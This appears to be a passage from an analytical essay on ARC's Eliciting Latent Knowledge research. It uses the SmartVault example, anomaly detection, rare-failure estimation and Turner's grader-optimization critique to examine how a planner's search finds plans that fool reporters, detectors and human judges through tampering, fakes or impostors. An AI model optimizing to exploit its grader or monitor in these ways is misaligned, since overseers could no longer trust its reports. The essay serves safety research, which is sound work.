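Making a reporter more cautious therefore helps only if it removes false "safe" answers faster than correct ones. Raising the threshold for "safe" may not do this, particularly if the reporter is most confident about the plans that fool it.

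Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that works in training but fails elsewhere has most likely started imitating human beliefs, so when reporters disagree, the alarming answer is probably the honest one. This reasoning fails if engineers train any of the reporters to raise alarms or to differ from the rest.

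If a plan is rejected whenever any reporter flags it, only one reporter has to flag each bad plan, which is easier to achieve than making a single reporter perfect. But each added reporter can also reject good plans. If each of 20 reporters wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, independently of the others, only 36% of good plans pass them all.

### The search that ARC hopes to keep

ARC hopes to keep the same powerful search, but it also sets aside Goodharting and the incentives of powerful optimizers. These choices are in tension because a powerful search makes a reporter's otherwise rare mistakes likely.

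Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this danger in a footnote to their example of the "A or B" reporter. They add that the tampering might come from the vault's own actions rather than a robber's, perhaps because no other kind of tampering would get a "yes" from this reporter. The planner would then be selecting actions because the reporter gets them wrong, though the report does not pursue the idea.

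Their reason for setting these problems aside is about the order of research. They expect some of them to come up in the course of solving ELK, and think it is easier to say what a solution should look like when facing a concrete case. This is sensible, but it makes the hope of keeping the same search conditional. If a reporter met ARC's standard on every reachable state, a stronger search would find no errors of translation, and the owner could search as widely as before without worrying about them. If the reporter only came close, there would be some amount of search beyond which it was unsafe, and nothing in ARC's standard indicates how much. (Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the premise and argues that a differently designed planner needs no such robust grader.)

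### Retraining on the planner's choices

The obvious way to remove the errors a planner finds is to train on them. Engineers run the planner against the current reporter, label the plans it picks, add them to the training data, retrain the reporter and repeat. Machine learning researchers call this adversarial training. It moves the training data toward the states that matter, and when the labels are right, each round removes some real errors.

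The difficulty is getting correct labels, because people often cannot tell what happened in the hard cases. A planner makes this worse by choosing plans that look good.

For the earlier planner, 10 bad plans in every 1,000,000 get a false "safe" answer and 1 plan works. Suppose people who study the accepted plans can recognize 6 of the 10 bad ones, and engineers label those 6 "not safe" and retrain with perfect success. The planner now accepts 5 plans in 1,000,000, of which 4 lose the diamond. Its choice is still bad 80% of the time, down from 91%. But people now label every accepted plan "safe", so further rounds produce no corrections, and the engineers may conclude they have finished.

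The 4 wrong labels also favor a human simulator over a direct translator. A direct translator would answer "not safe" for those plans, and training would penalize it for disagreeing with the labels. A human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and get a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues warn that any mistake in the labels has this effect.

Christiano and colleagues have several ideas for coping with imperfect labels. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative. AI critics could point out how the person might be wrong. Engineers could look for the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and relabel them carefully or drop them. The required accuracy depends on how many labels the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable,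 whereas a billion examples would require roughly 1 in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think even that rate may be achievable with enough care.

This seems plausible for ordinary states. But these remedies make the labels more reliable largely by leaving out cases people are unsure about. Many of the states a planner selects are such cases, so the states where labels are most needed are left unlabeled.

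People with AI assistance could label more of the planner's plans, but this would take extra computation. Christiano and colleagues compare AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with an imagined system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second system would take far more computation to train. If the same holds for the vault, teaching people enough to label the plans could take much more computation than training the predictor did, and the method would fail ARC's condition on computation.

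Engineers could also try to replace human judgment with a second model that predicts what would happen under each selected plan, and a classifier that looks for theft in the prediction. But the classifier checks only the forecast, so a plan would pass if its forecast hid the theft. To rely on the classifier, the engineers would need an honest account of the second model's latent knowledge about the outcome, which is what the reporter was supposed to provide.

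### Asking why the answer is "safe"

Engineers might not need labels for strange plans if they could detect when a "safe" answer was produced in a strange way. Christiano described this three-step approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022.

1. Engineers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
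2. They find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and its inputs, of why it predicts a diamond on screen in these cases. For example, the predictor may represent the cameras as picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When a new plan also leads to a predicted diamond on screen, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber made the fake to match. Usually, the picture stays the same because the atoms stayed where they were. That explanation does not apply here, so the detector flags the plan even if nobody knows how the swap worked.

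Christiano applies the check to the predicted video, but his general definition covers any number computed from a model's output, so engineers could also apply it to a reporter's answer. In the earlier example of the faulty dictionary, two of the predictor's nodes normally match because the tracking system follows the diamond, but under the bad plan they match because the system follows a fake. A good detector would flag this difference.

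A real explanation would involve many mechanisms, some of them bad. Christiano's rule for this case is deliberately conservative. Engineers choose a number ε that they believe is larger than the share of training cases that bad mechanisms, such as tampering, account for. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases could then be the complete set of good ones, so the detector flags a new plan if at least one such set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

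As an invented example, suppose that the diamond appears safe in the training cases because nobody tries to steal it (90%), because the door holds (9.979%), because sprinklers drive the robbers out (0.02%), or because somebody has tampered with the camera (0.001%).

| ε | A plan that relies on sprinklers | A plan that tampers with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.01% | Accepted | Flagged |
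| 0.0005% | Accepted | Accepted |

If the engineers set ε to 0.1%, the detector flags sprinklers as well as tampering, because it cannot rule out that sprinklers are a form of tampering. At 0.0005%, they have underestimated how much tampering the training cases contain, and the detector does not flag it. They need an ε above the share of training cases that involve tampering and below the share that involve the rarest good mechanism they want to use. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable, since engineers can prepare cleaner data or ask the planner for plans that work in more common ways.

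Christiano is more worried about good plans that work in a new way. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training cases, the diamond never stayed safe because of a clever defense against robbers. The detector may then flag such a defense as readily as it flags tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, thought that in the typical important case, we want to do things for unusual reasons. This seems right for the SmartVault, since the owner built it to find defenses that no person would have thought of.

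Christiano suggests using a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When a clever defense works, the diamond stays in place, which explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to fake each signal separately. The detector would therefore accept a new mechanism if it acts through the same common cause that normally makes the sensors agree. Two sensors would not be enough to catch a fake diamond with the right look and weight, because the fake would itself be a common cause of both signals. Christiano expects real cases to offer a much richer set of relationships, but he had mostly put this part of the work aside until he had a clearer notion of explanation.

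A planner that filters plans with such a detector searches for the detector's errors as well as the reporter's. The conservative rule helps because it rejects plans that are in doubt, but it would not catch the chilled door. The predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay safe because cold makes the door harder to force. That mechanism is familiar from its training, so the "safe" answer arises for a normal reason even though it is false.

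The largest obstacle is finding the explanations. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that explanations for the relevant behavior would be impossible to find. He remained optimistic, partly because the cases where his methods failed looked like ones where every approach to ELK would fail. In those cases, gradient descent could not learn an honest reporter even from correct labels.

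In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested simpler detectors on models trained to behave differently in different contexts. The detectors flagged inputs on which a model's internal activity differed substantially from that in a trusted setting. Some separated the two settings very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, and that high-stakes use would probably need advances in both detection and evaluation. A planner's owner needs a detector that works on whichever task the planner exploits.

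In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking only for himself, writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" there. He adds that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of his colleagues still think this is possible.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on estimating how often a model fails when the failures are too rare to show up in tests. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's basic scheme. Let *M* be a model, *D* a distribution of inputs, and *C* a detector that gives the probability that an output is catastrophic. Engineers would estimate the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over inputs *x* from *D*, and train the model to reduce it. However, a model smarter than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that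 the detector rates as harmless. And if catastrophes are rare, estimating the average by drawing random inputs takes far too long.

Solving the sampling problem would greatly help a planner's owner. Suppose engineers could show that a reporter gives false "safe" answers to only 1 in 10¹² of the plans a planner draws at random. By the selection bound, a search of 1,000,000 plans would then have at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of selecting one of those falsely approved plans. To show this by testing, the engineers would need about 3 trillion checks without an error.

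The Alignment Research Center's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, studied a small version of the problem. A language model always outputs its top-ranked next token, and the researchers estimate how often that is a particular token. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals did better than plain sampling. The team then turned to theory and to simpler networks with random weights.

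This later work centers on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that "mechanistic" methods, which work from the structure of the computation, can do at least as well as random sampling at estimating anything sampling can estimate. The Alignment Research Center has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

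An example from number theory shows how sampling and mechanistic estimates differ. Score each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even and 470 odd, for a total of 60. The sampling estimate is 60/1,000, or 0.06, which assumes that the other numbers follow the same pattern. The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores are evenly split and unrelated to one another. The observed scores then give no information about the others, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or practically zero. If the presumption is wrong, this estimate can be very poor. ARC responds that the pattern must then have some underlying structure, which a researcher could discover and give to the estimator as advice.

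Under the rule, engineers could not take 10,000 correct answers on ordinary states as evidence that the reporter will answer correctly on other states. They would have to derive its error rate from how it computes its answers.

ARC has such an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It estimates the network's average output on normally distributed inputs and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. But the accuracy is an average over random settings of the weights, and training produces weights that are far from random. ARC therefore wants to identify the structure that training adds to a network and feed it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that this part of the plan contains many half-baked ideas, and that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

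Analyzing a finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code except its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of them could reveal a rare failure, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. It also wants to train the model against the resulting estimate, which turns the estimator into another grader that optimization can exploit. The plan therefore needs an estimator that is robust to adversaries, and nobody has built one for a realistic network.

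*Heuristic explanations*, an outside overview of the agenda, still lists the worst case as ARC's target and estimates the effort at one to ten full-time researchers. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became skeptical. One of his objections is that some of what happens inside a network may have no deeper explanation. ARC would then need to separate these brute regularities from behavior that requires explaining, and he found it unclear where to draw the line. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC replied under Matolcsi's post on finding explanations that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions. The commenter called these answers bolder and easier to falsify, and expected ARC to succeed or fail faster as a result.

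Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the failure it estimates. The Alignment Research Center's plan calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function may be slow and impractical, since the estimator would not have to run it on every case. *A Mike's-Eye View* nevertheless describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. In the SmartVault, the function would have to assign a bad score to a state in which the diamond is gone but every camera still shows it. Engineers have no such definition in terms of the predictor's latent state. If they had one that was practical to run, they could use it in place of the reporter.

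## Whether narrow elicitation avoids the requirement

Nobody knows how to build a reporter that never gives a false "safe" answer on a state the planner can reach, which raises the question of whether a smaller task would be enough. ARC calls its aim "narrow" elicitation. "Narrow" can describe the range of questions people ask or the range of states on which the answers have to be right, and a reporter can be narrow in one sense but not the other.

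ARC uses "narrow" to describe the range of questions a reporter answers. A reporter that can answer only "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is about as narrow as possible, but if a planner filters plans by its answers, the reporter must answer that question on every state the planner comes across. Settling for correct answers on ordinary states is a separate idea with its own defenders. A reporter built to that standard might answer thousands of questions about the vault's wiring, guards and visitors, but be reliable only on ordinary days.

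### Asking why the picture looks normal

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that people can deploy powerful AI safely by asking only unambiguous questions about familiar things, even if important events happen that people have no way to ask about. They reason that a good future resembles a well-guarded diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. While things go well, nobody has to rule on borderline cases of "alive" or "healthy". If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject the plan without an exact answer.

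On this view, people mainly need to know why the humans in a predicted video look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the video would look the same if the camera were pointing at a film, if the figures were automata or actors, or if tiny computers were controlling the neurons of the original people. In each case, somebody has to do extra work to make the video look normal. A screen in front of a camera, for example, could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their day only because somebody made it do so.

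The reporter has to tell people whether the ordinary story is true, but it doesn't have to explain what happened if it isn't. If somebody kidnapped a man and put a double in his place, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of why the double looks like him. That explanation is wrong, but it tells people that the ordinary story does not apply.

One of their examples is an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think in terms of solid objects. Somebody asks whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no notion of a lasting chair, but it should answer "yes", because the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If somebody had swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, it would be plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened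 to it. That explanation would be just as false if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even though people could argue about whether it was still the same chair.

This handles a borderline case from the SmartVault, in which a plan replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. People can ask whether the result looks the same because the diamond simply stayed where it was. The answer is "no", so they do not need to decide whether the result is still "the diamond".

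Sometimes one such question isn't enough. Suppose people ask an AI for a strawberry on a plate, and the AI assembles one from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues do not expect a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" They suggest asking where the object came from.

1. Did somebody pick it from a strawberry plant?
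2. Did that plant grow from a strawberry seed?
3. Did the seed come from another strawberry plant?

The questions continue until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. The assembled strawberry fails the first question. Teaching a classifier which patterns of atoms are strawberries would require drawing a boundary that this chain of questions avoids.

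The method tolerates human concepts that are partly mistaken. Suppose people believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. The reporter should say that miasma was present, because the pattern people use the word for has something real behind it. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of ELK.

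### What the restriction leaves

A reporter that only has to answer narrow questions can ignore borderline cases. It doesn't have to teach people unfamiliar concepts or judge whether a plan is good overall.

A reporter that is asked only narrow questions still has to answer them correctly on every state the planner can select. The translation failures described earlier all involved simple questions. The "A or B" reporter and the dictionary that compared two of the predictor's nodes both failed on whether the diamond was in the vault. The difficulty came from the state that the plan produced. Narrow questions do not reduce *c* in the selection bound *c*ε, so they help only if reporters make fewer mistakes about plain concepts, which would lower ε. A tenfold reduction in ε would usefully let a planner draw ten times as many plans for the same bound on the risk, but the number of plans would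 still be limited.

A chain of questions does not provide redundancy either. Suppose people check a man's history by asking the reporter, for each of the past 365 days, whether he is the same person as the day before. If a double replaced him on day 200, the honest answer is "yes" for every other day, so the double passes if the reporter is wrong about day 200 alone. A planner that searches over plans can schedule the switch for whichever day the reporter gets wrong.

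### Where a plain question stops applying

ARC ignores borderline cases, but a reporter may need to recognize them. Miles notes in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that ELK is supposed to rely on human concepts without needing human values. He argues that this cannot work in very strange situations, because when people meet something new, they adjust their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about.

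A related post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, tries to turn this into an impossibility result. It assumes a training method that produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can label. Engineers could then add the new cases to the labeled set and train again. If they could always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, they could repeat this until the reporter was right about everything, including situations that would make people rethink their concepts. The labels would cover only objective questions, so the post asks where the necessary information about human values would come from.

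Commenters found gaps in this argument. One imagined a reporter that judges whether Hungarian articles are about astrology. If an article ends in a space, the reporter removes the space and judges the shorter article. Each round of training then extends the reporter to articles with one more space at the end, and this can go on forever without the reporter learning anything about astrology. Others objected that repeated training cannot create information that the original labels did not contain. One of the post's authors largely agreed, and said the repetition was meant to seem strange because its strangeness casts doubt on the two conditions. The post does not claim a formal proof.

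Its example of a dog is more persuasive than the general argument. A robot surgeon finds a plan that turns a dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ works, so the answer to "Is the dog healthy?" is arguably "yes". But many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog cannot digest any food on Earth, so it starves. Asking whether the dog would be able to eat would reveal the problem, but an owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would not think to ask, and an autopsy would show him nothing wrong. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original. The author argues that a system has to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to know that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds.

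One commenter replied that the reporter can return "ambiguous" in such cases, and that a planner looking for a clear "yes" can choose a future where the question has a clear answer. Another pointed out that ARC excludes cases where the question itself becomes unclear, so a reporter that fails on them has not failed at ELK.

These replies show that nobody needs a complete theory of when a diamond is a diamond. The planner needs only one good plan, and there should be plenty far from any borderline case. But the reporter has to return "ambiguous" reliably. If it returns "yes" for the mirrored dog, the surgeon can pick that plan, even though ARC would have excluded the case. So the reporter needs a cautious boundary that is reliable for every plan the planner might consider.

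Asking about causal history gives a rough boundary of this kind. A mirrored dog is not healthy for the usual reason, so a reporter that could recognize the usual reason would reject the plan without knowing anything about digestion. It would also reject the harmless mirrored diamond, and probably some surgery that would have saved the dog in an unfamiliar way. A co-author of the post warns in the comments that a system that forbids all very sophisticated plans will lose out to less careful systems.

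### From plain answers to a choice of plan

The diamond's owner can discard every plan that gets a "no", but an AI with wider duties has to compare plans that all keep people alive. The obvious question for comparing them, "How good are the consequences of this plan?", is far outside narrow elicitation. Judging the distant future may require concepts that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

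Christiano and colleagues propose that people judge only what they can judge now and pass the rest on. In a simple deterministic world, the procedure would work as follows.

1. The AI considers many actions, each leading to its own possible future. These futures contain people to whom the user could hand over the decision, usually the user himself a day later.
2. The user compares these people by asking plain questions about what happened to them over the next 24 hours. If tomorrow's self has eaten in one future and missed a meal in another, he will probably prefer the one who has eaten. He picks his favorite, H₁.
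3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same set of futures, again using plain questions. This person is H₂.
4. The process continues through H₃, H₄ and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person judges only a short step, but later people have had time to learn, so they can have informed opinions about matters the user does not yet understand. Christiano and colleagues compare this to ordinary life, in which people make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and have to trust that the sequence leads somewhere good. The AI needs to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. It does not need to foresee the opinions of distant generations in detail.

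The proposal assumes that people can be kept safe with fairly few resources while the AI does this, that waiting is acceptable, and that both the AI and the people in the chain can do basic reasoning about the situation. Christiano and colleagues offer it to illustrate why narrow answers might suffice, and they leave many details open. Since real futures involve chance, each step would involve choosing among probability distributions over people, and it is not obvious how to combine their preferences. The AI would also have to answer conditional questions, such as what the user would say next week if it took one action now and another later.

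The procedure puts the reporter's plain answers under repeated selection pressure. At every step, someone picks a favorite from all the futures the AI is considering, and those answers determine which future person looks best. If the reporter wrongly describes an impostor as a well-fed, unharmed version of the user, the impostor can be chosen, and from then on the AI follows its predictions of what the impostor would choose.

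Suppose each step has some fixed chance of picking an impostor, that the steps are independent, and that the chain never recovers from a mistake. With one step a day, the chance that no step has picked an impostor falls as follows.

| Chance of an impostor at each step | Clean chain after one year | Clean chain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

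These are chances after selection. If each person chooses the best of 1,000 independently drawn futures, the selection bound guarantees the bottom row only when the reporter mistakes an impostor for the user in at most 1 draw in 100 million. The steps would not be independent, and this may make things worse. Everyone in the chain picks from the same set of futures, so an impostor who fails to appeal to H₁ is still available to H₂, whose tastes may differ slightly.

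In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest helping people with their choices, for example by having two powerful AI systems debate whom to pick. Each side would ultimately support its claims with the reporter's answers. This could expose an impostor that a person would have missed. But a debater trying to win also has a reason to look for questions that the reporter gets wrong in its favor, so the search would cover questions as well as futures. In another footnote, they let the user hand over to a range of people instead of a single favorite when he suspects "adverse selection", meaning that the person who looks best is unusually likely to choose badly. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and spreading the choice weakens it.

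### Manipulation that leaves no trace

Even with a perfect reporter, the chain of delegates can go wrong because people change in ways that no plain question reveals. For example, a marketer's carefully chosen advertisement might lead a viewer, years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. If he is in the chain, the last person may approve of a world full of paperclips, and the AI will help bring it about.

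The reporter fails to flag this because narrow elicitation treats anything people do not understand as chance. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the limit by imagining tiny machines in Bob's brain. If Alice asks him for a number between 1 and 10 and the machines make him say "7", "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no other for such choices. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", the reporter should not claim that he answered from memory. That claim is plainly false, and it concerns a process people do have a model of, which is how Bob recalls facts. The advertisement affects a part of the mind that people have no model of, so its influence does not contradict anything they understand.

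A more ambitious reporter could tell the viewer whether something he would not approve of had influenced him, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could produce one. Their remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Before the viewer sees any advertisement, he does not care which one he sees, so he considers the future selves who saw different ones equally good. Almost all of them would dislike a world devoted to paperclips. The AI should therefore judge outcomes by the average opinion of these selves rather than by the opinion of the self who saw the advertisement the marketer chose.

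If there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and the self manipulated by one of them rates the paperclip world +1 while the selves who saw the other 999 rate it −1, the average is −0.998, so the AI avoids that world. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works or know that it was manipulative. In terms of the selection bound, the marketer made one advertisement 1,000 times more likely than chance would, and averaging reverses this.

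Averaging also makes rare errors by the reporter less harmful. If one of 1,000 selves that look equally good is an impostor the reporter failed to recognize, it gets only a thousandth of the weight. Averaging doesn't help if the reporter's mistake makes one future look better than all the others, because the user will then choose that future instead of averaging it with the rest.

Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess and admit to several difficulties. The AI has to work out what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. It can compare its own possible actions fairly easily, since it considers them anyway, but another agent's options are much harder to reason about, and it may not be able to follow a cleverer agent at all. They hope that an AI that can predict roughly what an adversary's optimization will achieve could also predict roughly what would have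 happened without it. They say this is far from certain and may remain an open problem even if ELK is solved.

The AI may also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to gain resources for them in a competitive economy. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that a future would not score better by making its inhabitants easy to please. But the judges might then have different preferences from the people whose lives they judge.

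Averaging can also give the wrong answer without any manipulation. Suppose people stay sane only in air much like today's, and in most other mixtures lose their reason too slowly for any observer to notice. An AI that averaged over many mixtures would conclude that the sane people were the abnormal ones. Christiano and colleagues would let arguments override the average, in particular the argument that one situation is most like the conditions humans are adapted to. They would not simply trust what happens by default, because a manipulator may have arranged it.

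The remedy is plausible. It spares the reporter from having to detect subtle manipulation, but it shifts much of the burden to the predictor, which has to give sound answers about futures that never happen and so can't be checked against camera footage.

### When correctness on ordinary states is enough

The other meaning of "narrow" is that the reporter is reliable only on states like those where people have checked it. This is enough for some jobs. The main condition is that its answers do not influence which states it is later used on.

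Monitoring can meet this condition. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 vaults that people run by fixed routines, and 100 of them lose a diamond each year without the owner noticing. A reporter that misses 3% of losses would leave about 3 undetected instead of 100. Its mistakes still do harm, but nobody has searched for them, so they should be about as frequent as they were in validation. This changes if robbers learn what the reporter misses, or if engineers adjust a planner until the alarms stop, either of which turns the monitor into a grader.

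In the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano suggests that engineers could shut a system down when a detector flags it and retrain it on the case that triggered the alarm. He warns that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because people may be unable to label the case correctly.

An audit can use a reporter that is often wrong if engineers know its error rates. Suppose the reporter flags 90% of bad plans and 2% of good ones, and it flags 376 of 10,000 past plans. If *b* is the share of bad plans, then 0.9*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*) = 0.0376, so *b* is 2%. The auditor learns how well the vault is run without knowing which flags are correct. But if a planner had used the same reporter to choose those 10,000 plans, the reporter would already have called every one of them "safe", so the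 audit would flag none of them, however many were bad.

A planner can also use such a reporter safely if it chooses only among familiar plans. If there are 200 procedures, engineers can try each one, and the worst case is the worst of the 200 results. The circumstances must be familiar too, because the latent state depends on the observations as well as the actions. For example, closing the inner gate may protect the diamond in every trial but fail when the robbers are already behind it.

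Open search over plans breaks the condition completely, since the answers decide which states come up.

One compromise is to let the planner search freely but have the reporter answer "no" on any unfamiliar state. If engineers could identify the familiar states perfectly, the reporter's errors on unfamiliar ones would not let a bad plan through. *implications of automated ontology identification* notes that a reporter could trivially meet its safety condition by memorizing the labeled cases and refusing all others, so the paper also requires at least one correct "yes" outside those cases. A commenter proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs automatically. An author replied that the detector would have to ignore harmless novelty, such as a diamond lying at a new angle, but catch harmful novelty, such as a mirrored patient. The planner's search would also find the detector's errors, so the detector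 would then need the worst-case guarantee.

Another commenter defended a position in between. There seem to be many cases where people cannot tell whether the diamond is in the vault, even though the meaning of the question is perfectly clear. The commenter expected that, under fairly weak assumptions, a reporter could extend its labeled examples to a larger set that is definitely "not going too far", for instance by including whatever follows logically from them. This would help a planner, which could search inside the larger set. The planner's safety would depend on where that set ends, and the commenter did not explain how to find this boundary for a real predictor.

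Christiano and colleagues report that people who expect a worst-case solution to be unnecessary have two hopes, one of which is that ELK will be easy because models trained on questions with known answers will also answer harder ones honestly. Recent evidence gives this hope limited support. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets to test methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise. Some methods use no labels, and others train on easy cases in the hope that the model will handle hard ones. Combining the two approaches or using ensembles sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on the paper's three challenges.

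The other hope is to avoid the hard cases by building only weaker AI systems, using techniques such as debate that break a task into pieces people can understand. These systems would then help find a lasting solution. This would keep the states ordinary, which is a coherent reason to settle for less than worst-case correctness. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano welcomes practical methods that would work for realistic networks, even if they eventually stopped working for more capable ones.

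Christiano and colleagues object that both hopes may fail, particularly if AI advances quickly or developers do not coordinate. They also think studying ELK would show how far to trust methods that break tasks into pieces, and when it is unsafe to let an AI optimize a piece end to end. A person may understand that one piece of the task is to lock the vault. But if the AI chooses how to lock it by searching through millions of plans and keeping the one that the reporter labels safe, the person is again relying on the reporter's answer about a state the search selected.

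## Whether changing the planner removes the need for a worst-case reporter

If a planner searches millions of plans for one that the reporter calls "safe", the reporter must almost never call an unsafe plan safe. Instead of perfecting the reporter, engineers could make the planner search less or stop optimizing for the reporter's answer.

Alex Turner made the most radical proposal of this kind in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker. He argues that nobody should build an agent whose goal is a high score from a grader, and that engineers should instead train agents that value the outcome itself.

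### An actor and a grader

Turner considers designs with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose people want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. Suppose also that training works perfectly and gives the actor exactly the goal its designers intended, which is to find the plan with the highest grade. If some plan makes the grader return an enormous number without producing any diamonds, that plan is excellent by the actor's standard, and a more capable actor is more likely to find it.

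The actor can do this without tampering with any equipment. The grader can be a mathematical function that the actor evaluates internally, or the verdict a wise person would give after long thought. Turner expects nearly every such function to have inputs that fool it, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. He was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

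He illustrates the argument with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care intensely about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. At first, both boys do their schoolwork. But the boy who pursues her ratings chooses plans by consulting his mental model of her, and she is a flawed judge. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that involve him, so the boy starts to spend more time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws, and he may eventually discover that writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head at a certain angle makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, whereas good behavior earns eight or nine.

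The boy who cares about the work itself also evaluates plans, and he drops a plan if he predicts it will leave him idle. But he doesn't want a plan merely because it earns a high rating. In Turner's example, he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse to walk away. He finds a good plan because he wants to work, and he never searches for the plan he would rate highest. Turner therefore limits his objection to agents that optimize mainly or only for the grade.

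He explicitly applies the objection to ELK. One of the schemes he wants researchers to abandon is asking whether an ELK "direct reporter" outputs that the diamond is in the room. He adds in a footnote that earlier that year he had analyzed how a brute-force search over plans might exploit a direct translator. He doesn't claim that the translator would be dishonest, and elsewhere he accepts that it would solve ELK for narrow questions such as whether the diamond is in the room.

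The argument about what an actor wants does not apply to every planner in the SmartVault. A loop that tries each action sequence in turn wants nothing, but it still selects plans that the reporter misjudges. For this case, Turner argues separately that choosing the best of all possible plans requires a grader that judges even the most misleading ones correctly. He expects the problem to be mild when the set of possible actions is small, and absent when people simply list a few plans they approve of, because there is then no grader to fool. But he thinks this protection disappears when people want a plan they could not have specified themselves, which is the kind of plan the owner built the SmartVault to find.

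### Whether people can do without the search

In one reply to Turner, a commenter who appears to be Christiano described Turner's position as declining to play the game. The commenter argued that telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans might be enough if planning turns out not to be very effective, or if everyone can be persuaded that it is too dangerous. Otherwise, somebody will have to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. The commenter offered to withdraw the objection if Turner had a new way to do that.

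Turner answered that he does not want to avoid planning. He objects that certain designs must be robust against every possible plan, an extremely hard problem that other designs would not have. He also said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, since an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

Wei Dai, another participant, argued that if one developer builds an AI that picks the best of all plans and another builds one that does not, the second AI should lose a fair contest. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its judgment against the most deceptive ones. An agent that never considers those plans can spend that effort on something useful.

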